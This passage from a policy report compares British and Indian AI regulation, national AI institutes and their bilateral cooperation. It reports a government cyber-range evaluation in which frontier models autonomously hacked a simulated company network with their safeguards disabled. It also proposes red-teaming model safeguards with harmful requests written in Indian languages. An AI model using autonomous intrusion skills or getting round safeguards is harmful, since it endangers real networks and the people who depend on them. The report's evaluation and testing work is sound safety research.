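1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an essential service or to certain digital and IT providers.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
3. An incident affecting those systems could disrupt the customer's service.
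4. The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or on daily life.

An AI developer could meet these conditions without operating anything like a power station. Suppose an electricity company pays to use a model on the developer's servers to balance supply and demand. The developer supplies the company directly, and a failure of those servers could interrupt the power supply. If the company used the model only to draft press releases, the developer would not meet the third condition.

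Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the developer of an open-weight model could also be covered. This is less obvious, because an energy firm that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers may have no contract with the developer. A regulator would then have to explain how publishing a file amounts to direct supply.

Smith says the new clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a milder aim of learning how AI security incidents occur and preventing them from happening again. Both accounts could be right if the clause grants a wide power and ministers later decide how much of it to use.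 Telecompaper adds that secondary legislation will follow, meaning regulations that ministers make under an act, much as MeitY makes rules under the Information Technology Act.

Martin (2026), in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*, reports that an earlier set of amendments, from August, would let a senior minister order firms in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier on national security grounds, or to disable products they had already installed. Ministers would have to publish a notice naming the firm that received the order, but not the supplier, and would have no duty to send the supplier a copy. Britain used similar powers, with more transparency, to restrict Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. Applied to AI, the power would partly fill the committee's seventh gap, because ministers could have a model removed from power stations and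 hospitals but not from ordinary users' phones.

Smith's main complaint is that Parliament has too little opportunity to scrutinise the clause. The government introduced it after the Commons had passed the bill, at the last stage that allows substantial amendments, and Smith expected the following Monday, 26 October, to be the only real opportunity to examine it. Ministers have responded by promising consultation. Narayan undertook to consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators concerned, and industry will have a say on the secondary legislation. This should help companies more than Parliament, which can normally approve or reject such regulations but cannot amend them.

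Smith also fears that Britain will get new models later. He cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. The concern is reasonable, since Britain has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own and needs the best models to find flaws in its software. However, these delays occurred when Britain had no frontier AI law, so the figure cannot be used to estimate how much a testing power would add to them.

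At the end of November the bill was still not law. The Lords and Commons must first agree on the same text. On 30 November, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office promised to pass the bill and to table another amendment committing the government to review whether the new rules should cover its own services. Their omission had just become conspicuous because of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham suspected AI tools had enabled.

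### The November letter and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of advanced AI, and he asked it to publish the letter the next day, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. He told the committee that, judging by his conversations with the institute and the heads of AI companies, AI development might soon involve few or no humans. AI could then improve itself in ways that people might not understand or be able to control.

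Burnham's main response was diplomatic. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes India, in 2027. He wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
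- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The second and third guardrails match the gaps in incident reporting and verification that the business committee identified. The committee wanted British law to fill them, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). In the meantime, he asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

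A good argument for this order is that a common standard would reach developers that British law can hardly touch, and no country would fear losing investment by adopting it alone. But the compact needs the agreement of the United States, which, like Britain, refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. Even if the G20 agreed on all four guardrails, each country would still have to decide how to make its companies follow them. A British bill held back until the compact is agreed might therefore be delayed well into 2027, though the government itself has warned of developments that could come soon.

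### India's rules on synthetic content

By then, India had been enforcing new duties for nine months. On 10 February 2026 MeitY issued the Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026, which took effect ten days later. They turn much of what the ministry had said about deepfakes in its advisories into binding rules.

The amendment applies to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video created or altered by computer that appear real and depict a person or event in a way viewers are likely to take as genuine. The definition excludes ordinary text, good-faith edits that do not distort the meaning, such as colour correction, and the routine preparation of documents or training materials.

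An intermediary that offers a tool for making such content must use reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful material, including child abuse images, intimate images made without consent, false documents and deceptive depictions of real people. It must also label lawful material prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with an identifier for the service that produced it. It may not let users remove the label or the metadata. These requirements are an example of the techno-legal approach. MeitY proposed in October 2025 that a label should cover at least 10 percent of an image, but it dropped the figure from the final rules.

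Indian law requires large social networks to ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and display a label if it is. The check is important because a person who makes a deepfake to deceive others is unlikely to declare it. It is also the hardest part, especially when the tool that made the video did not add the required metadata.

The amendment shortens the time for removal too:

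| What the platform receives | Previous limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or authorised government notice about unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint from the person shown in an intimate image or an impersonation, including a morphed image | 24 hours | 2 hours |

Removing an image within two hours rather than a day may stop it from spreading, which helps the victim. But the short deadline gives a platform little time to check whether a complaint is true. The platform risks its safe harbour if it wrongly leaves something online and faces no comparable penalty for taking down a lawful parody, so a cautious platform will tend to remove content before checking the complaint.

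The new duties apply only to intermediaries, and the November guidelines had already raised doubts about whether AI developers count as intermediaries. A social network plainly has to comply, but the developer of an image generator could argue in court that it creates content and is therefore not an intermediary. It would then have no safe harbour, which may be reason enough to add the labels.

### The delayed consultation paper

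A new statute could remove that doubt, and Indian officials became more open to one from July. After Krishnan's remarks that month, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, announced on 8 October that the government would publish a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he called safety "the most important point" and deepfakes a nuisance that could do great damage to society. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the consultation paper would also cover skills, inclusion and limits on harm.

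Vaishnaw said on that occasion that legislation alone could not govern AI, asked for "a techno-legal solution" and gave industry the primary responsibility for dealing with the risks. He did not promise an AI act, and his remarks would be consistent with another amendment to the 2021 rules. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that he went further at a conference in New Delhi on 23 October, saying that the risks of AI now warranted a law. Ten months earlier, his junior minister had seen no need for a cross-sector law.

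The month passed without a consultation paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models, amid international concern about AI and encryption. This explanation is partly reasonable, because a paper about deepfakes would look dated if autonomous hacking had become the most urgent danger. But new models will keep appearing, so the ministry could give the same reason next month. The delay also pushes back every later step. MeitY took ten months to get from the draft of its non-binding guidelines to the final version, and a statute would also need a bill and votes in both houses of Parliament.

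### One model in both countries

Suppose an American company releases a frontier model in Britain and India on the same day in December 2026. In each country, someone uses the model to make a fake sexual video of a colleague and posts it on a large social network, and an energy firm comes to depend on the model to manage its grid. The table shows what each government could demand now, what it has proposed, and what it can only request.

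| Step | Status | Britain | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | In force | No general duty to submit the model for testing or approval | No general duty to submit the model; labels and filters for realistic media if the company is an intermediary |
| Release | Pending | No bill covering release to the public | Consultation paper, delayed |
| Release | Voluntary | Early access for the AI Security Institute | Published risk reports, as the guidelines advise |
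| Deepfake | In force | Sharing the video is a crime, and the network must remove it swiftly once aware of it | The network must remove it within two hours of the victim's complaint |
| Deepfake | Pending | Possible regulations under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Consultation paper, which is to cover deepfakes |
| Deepfake | Voluntary | Further filters in the model | Further detection and labelling tools |
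| Energy firm | In force | The firm must manage cyber risks and report significant incidents | The firm must report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours |
| Energy firm | Pending | Testing and inspection of the developer as a critical supplier; orders to stop using the model | Consultation paper, delayed |
| Energy firm | Voluntary | Developer's cooperation with an investigation | Reports to the proposed AI incident database |

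On the day of release, the company could lawfully refuse the AI Security Institute's request for early access. It would also not need a licence in India, although the Indian government still asks platforms to label unreliable models under its advisory of 15 March 2024.

India's law is more specific once the video exists. The victim can rely on a two-hour limit, and the model's developer may have broken the rules by failing to block the video. In Britain, the Online Safety Act 2023 puts the main duty on the social network. Ministers could try to extend duties to the developer through the Crime and Policing Act, but they would first have to write the regulations.

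The positions are reversed for the energy firm. If the British bill passes with the October clause, a regulator could designate the developer as a critical supplier, and the government could then require tests of a model that the company had been free to release untested. This would be the strongest British power, but it would apply only after an essential service had come to rely on the model. The Indian government could demand an incident report from its energy firm after an attack, including one on an AI system. But if a routine update made the model's forecasts worse, the firm might have nothing to report to CERT-In, and the guidelines would leave it to decide whether to tell anyone.

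## The two national AI institutes and joint work between the governments

Neither government can yet order a developer to submit a frontier model for testing before release, so what officials learn about such a model depends on the developer's cooperation and the government's own technical staff. Britain has a central testing body with technical staff and cooperation from developers. India has a network of universities, companies and public bodies that mostly studies other problems. The two governments have so far worked together more on using AI than on testing it.

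### The AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the UK institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the summit Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had started that spring with £100 million of public money. Its job was to test advanced models, do basic research on safety and share its findings with policymakers, companies and other countries. By its own account, it had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and about £66 million a year in funding.

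In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and directed it to focus on risks with serious security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His department said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This matters for cooperation with India, where bias is one of the main subjects of publicly funded safety research.

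The institute's place in government has since become less clear. It began inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Burnham merged with the business department in July 2026 (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). In September, *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026) reported that parts of DSIT had still not been assigned to a department. The institute's web page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) still placed it in DSIT in December. But the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, had announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung also became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, which suggests that the institute now works closely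 with the centre of government.

The British institute obtains models by agreement. Leading companies promised it priority access in 2023, and in 2025 the British government signed non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Companies have reason to cooperate because the institute can consult the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, which knows things about real attacks that a private tester may not. A company that refused would also strengthen the case for a law requiring access. Still, the developer decides which version to share and when, and the pending cyber security bill would change this only where an essential service relies on the developer.

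### The Zero Energy test

A test the institute published on 1 December 2026 shows how useful this access can be. The institute runs "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges.

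The hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The institute worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*). In earlier ranges, the builders deliberately left a weak path for models to find. This time they planted none and followed many of the practices that experts recommend to real companies, so a model would have to find an unintended weakness to get in.

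The testers gave three OpenAI models this task without human help. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median time fell by 64 percent and the median cost by 61 percent from GPT-6 Astra to its successor. The models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

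Twelve successes in twelve runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can reliably defeat this network. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would succeed twelve times in a row only about one time in twenty. But every run attacked the same network, so we cannot infer from these results how often the model would defeat a different one.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. A setup error gave the model a head start, no security team was watching, and the institute had tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. Testing without safeguards instead shows what the model could do if someone found a way round them. Governments need to know this when they plan their defences, and if a model runs only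 on its developer's servers, they need the developer's help to find out.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before the model was public. OpenAI launched it within about a week and rated it "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level on the company's own scale. The institute's results supported that rating, and the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience. The government had an independent check on OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and defenders had a warning. But the institute could not have delayed the launch if its results had contradicted OpenAI's rating.

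### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

Ashwini Vaishnaw announced India's institute in late January 2025, together with the first 18,000 processors of the IndiaAI Mission. IndiaAI, the mission's operating body, says in *India Takes the Lead* (2025) that the institute follows a "hub and spoke" model, in which the mission runs the hub, and universities, research institutions and companies join it and take on projects. IndiaAI wants the institute to produce home-grown AI safety research that is relevant to the developing world. Under the November 2025 guidelines, the institute is also meant to provide technical advice.

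Universities, start-ups, legal entities and government agencies could apply to a call for partners that closed on 9 June 2025. Each successful applicant was to set up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" to carry out its share of the work, according to fundsforNGOs, a website that lists grants.

Part of the research programme is older than the institute. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024) that it had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies about how a safety institute should work. By then the mission had already selected a first group of eight projects. NDTV lists their themes:

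- machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model
- synthetic data
- reducing bias
- ethical frameworks
- tools that protect privacy
- explainable AI
- governance testing
- auditing algorithms

The hosts include the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Roorkee, the National Institute of Technology in Raipur, and the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology in Pune.

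The mission opened a second call on 10 December 2024 and received more than 400 proposals. In October 2025 it announced that it had chosen five (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI selects 5 projects to advance safe and trusted AI in country* describes them. IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras are building a system for detecting and governing deepfakes. IIT Mandi and the forensic service of the state of Himachal Pradesh are developing AI Vishleshak, a tool meant to detect faked recordings and forged signatures. The other three projects cover real-time detection of voice deepfakes, gender bias in language models for agriculture, and penetration testing, in which researchers attack a language model to find its weaknesses.

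The farming project shows why India wants its own research. A model that treats every farmer as a man might give a woman worse advice about credit or land. Testers who wrote their questions for British users could easily miss this problem, which would also affect far more people in India than in Britain.

### How far the institutes can be compared

The British institute has far more money. Its funding was £66 million in 2025, while the mission's whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar has 20 crore rupees (roughly £2 million), or about £400,000 a year. If the mission spent the full 20 crore on the thirteen projects, each would receive about £150,000. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because salaries are lower in India and host institutions may pay some of the researchers themselves, but no plausible adjustment would close it.

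Staff numbers are harder to compare because the British institute can count its own employees, while the researchers in India work for partner institutions. An Indian total would depend on whether it included, for example, a professor who spends one day a week on a project. Even an accurate total would be a poor guide to how many people the Indian government could assign to an urgent test.

The two institutes also need different kinds of access to AI models. To measure how well a new model can hack, the British institute needs an unreleased version, preferably without safeguards. An Indian team studying bias or deepfakes can do much of its work with products that anyone can use. The Indian projects therefore depend less on the goodwill of foreign companies, but they would give the government little warning about a dangerous new model.

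None of the thirteen projects focuses on loss of control or autonomous hacking, although the Indian guidelines list loss of control among the main risks of AI. The projects overlap more with British work in other areas. British researchers who work on fraud and child sexual abuse could clearly use deepfake detectors, and the Indian penetration-testing tools could help test the safeguards of frontier models.

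There is too little evidence to compare the quality of the institutes' research. The Zero Energy results include success rates, times and costs, so outsiders can debate what they mean. The Indian project announcements show which risks officials consider important, but a title is not enough to judge a deepfake detector. Outsiders would need its error rates on recordings it was not trained on, preferably in several Indian languages.

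### The AI summits and the network of institutes

The governments' priorities also diverged at the international AI summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, both signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, both supported a ministerial statement. Britain was also part of a smaller group of ten countries and the European Union that agreed to connect their work on the science of AI safety. India, which did not yet have a safety institute, was not.

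Britain and India disagreed over the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Modi co-chaired the summit with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, and India signed the declaration, which was on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain refused to sign, objecting that the text was not practical enough about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026 and organised it around "people, planet and progress". Britain had started the series to discuss the dangers of frontier models, but India used its summit mainly to discuss how more countries could benefit from AI.

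The Seoul group's plan led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members included Britain and Kenya, so a country did not need to be rich or have its own frontier developer to join. India was not a founding member, and its institute began two months after the meeting, too late to help set up the network. Britain became the network's coordinator in 2025, which puts it in a good position to involve India in joint tests.

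### The bilateral record

The table separates what the two governments have agreed or funded from what they have only discussed.

| Date | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Memorandum on research and innovation | Signed, with some funding for AI research |
| July 2024 | Technology Security Initiative | Agreed; covers AI and six other fields |
| October 2025 | Joint Centre for AI | Established; leaders announced no sum |
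| October 2025 | Connectivity and Innovation Centre | Funded with at least £24 million, for telecoms |
| February and June 2026 | Meetings of ministers and officials | Talks |
| October 2026 | Science and Innovation Council | AI among the subjects of the accompanying talks |
| December 2026 | AI Adoption Accelerator | Four company pilots selected |
| December 2026 | Closer work on AI security and G20 standards | Stated hope |

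The 2023 memorandum came before either country had an AI institute. It made India a partner in Britain's International Science Partnerships Fund, which had an initial £119 million, according to the UK government's *UK and India sign landmark research agreement*. That sum was for work with many countries. Chemistry World reports that the agreement included funding for research on AI, machine learning and bio-imaging.

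David Lammy, then British foreign secretary, launched the Technology Security Initiative with the Indian government in New Delhi on 24 July 2024. It added a security channel to the governments' joint work, and the two countries' national security advisers oversee it. The initiative covers AI, telecoms, critical minerals, semiconductors, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced materials.

The Joint Centre for AI is the two governments' main joint AI project. Modi and Keir Starmer, then British prime minister, included it in their Vision 2035 plan in July 2025 and welcomed its establishment that October in the UK government's *India-UK Joint Statement* (2025). The centre is meant to advance "responsible and trustworthy AI" in health, climate, financial technology and engineering biology. Its work could include safety research, such as checking a diagnostic model for bias, but the listed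 areas are fields in which people use AI, and they do not include cyberattacks or the testing of frontier models.

The leaders committed £24 million over four years to the Connectivity and Innovation Centre, according to UKRI's *New initiatives launched during Prime Minister visit to India*. Its researchers will use AI to improve 6G and satellite networks and will work on telecoms security, so it would be misleading to count the money as spending on AI safety.

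The 2026 meetings produced less. During the New Delhi summit, Narayan and India's science minister, Jitendra Singh, reviewed the 2023 memorandum (News On AIR, *Union Minister Jitendra Singh meets UK’s AI and Online Safety Minister*, 2026). In June the two foreign ministers discussed opportunities in AI, but the memorandum they concluded was on a maritime security centre (Deccan Chronicle, *India, UK Unveil New Initiatives on Critical Minerals, Maritime Security*, 2026). Later that month the Indian high commissioner in London discussed AI with DSIT's top official (IANS, *India, UK discuss advancing collaborations in AI, emerging technologies*, 2026).

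In October, Singh and Jonathan Reynolds, the British business and science secretary, attended the eighth meeting of the Science and Innovation Council, the main body for scientific cooperation between the two countries (Odisha Diary's *Dr Jitendra Singh and United Kingdom (UK) Minister Jonathan Reynolds advance India-UK* (2026)). IANS's *India, UK explore cooperation in space, civil nuclear energy and emerging technologies* (2026) describes their bilateral talks on 12 October, which dealt mostly with space and nuclear energy. AI came up alongside quantum technology and cybersecurity, but IANS reports no agreement on it.

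Narayan's five-day visit in December had more specific results. The AI Adoption Accelerator pairs British AI companies with Indian firms that will try out their products. Cabinet Office's *British AI innovators team up with leading Indian tech firms* (2026) names the four winners of a competition:

- Disseqt AI will work with the financial technology company CRED on ways to stress-test, monitor and govern AI agents.
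- Exception will try out agents for regulated sectors such as finance with Infosys.
- Vortex IQ will help HCL Technology to find money that a company has earned but failed to collect.
- Network Science will connect more than 100 business systems with several AI models, also with HCL.

Only the Disseqt pilot is mainly about safety, and it deals with the agents one company uses rather than the dangers of new frontier models. The Cabinet Office did not say how much money the pilots would receive. The two governments also launched a hackathon with the Indian company Eros Innovation, in which British and Indian students will develop "practical, responsible AI tools" for industry.

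### Do the institutes work together?

Neither the leaders' statement of October 2025 nor the Cabinet Office's announcement of the December 2026 visit mentions a working agreement between the two institutes. One may still exist, since researchers can exchange methods without a public document. But Narayan's comments in webindia123's *UK, India focusing on semiconductor, AI security partnerships* suggest that much remains to be done. He named AI security as the third priority, after semiconductors and AI adoption, and said, "I think we can do a lot more together." He also hoped that the two countries would lead work on technical standards in the G20, where Britain is promoting its Manchester Compact.

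Most of the joint work that has a named project is therefore on research and adoption. One reason may be that the existing forums bring together the wrong officials for model testing. The Indian delegation at the October talks came from the Department of Science and Technology, while the IndiaAI Safety Institute belongs to MeitY. Reynolds's department has absorbed much of DSIT, but the Cabinet Office now announces Narayan's visits and the AI Security Institute's appointments. The national security advisers could coordinate across these departments through the Technology Security Initiative.

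The institutes could start with a modest joint test of whether a model's safeguards work in Indian languages. Safeguards that work well in English may fail in Hindi or Tamil, especially if the developer tested them mainly in English. Researchers at an Indian cell could write harmful requests in several Indian languages, and the British institute could try them on an unreleased model. The British institute could then share the failure rates without sharing access to the model. It would still need the developer's permission to share results before release, and both governments would have to agree on who could see the requests that succeeded, because criminals could use them.
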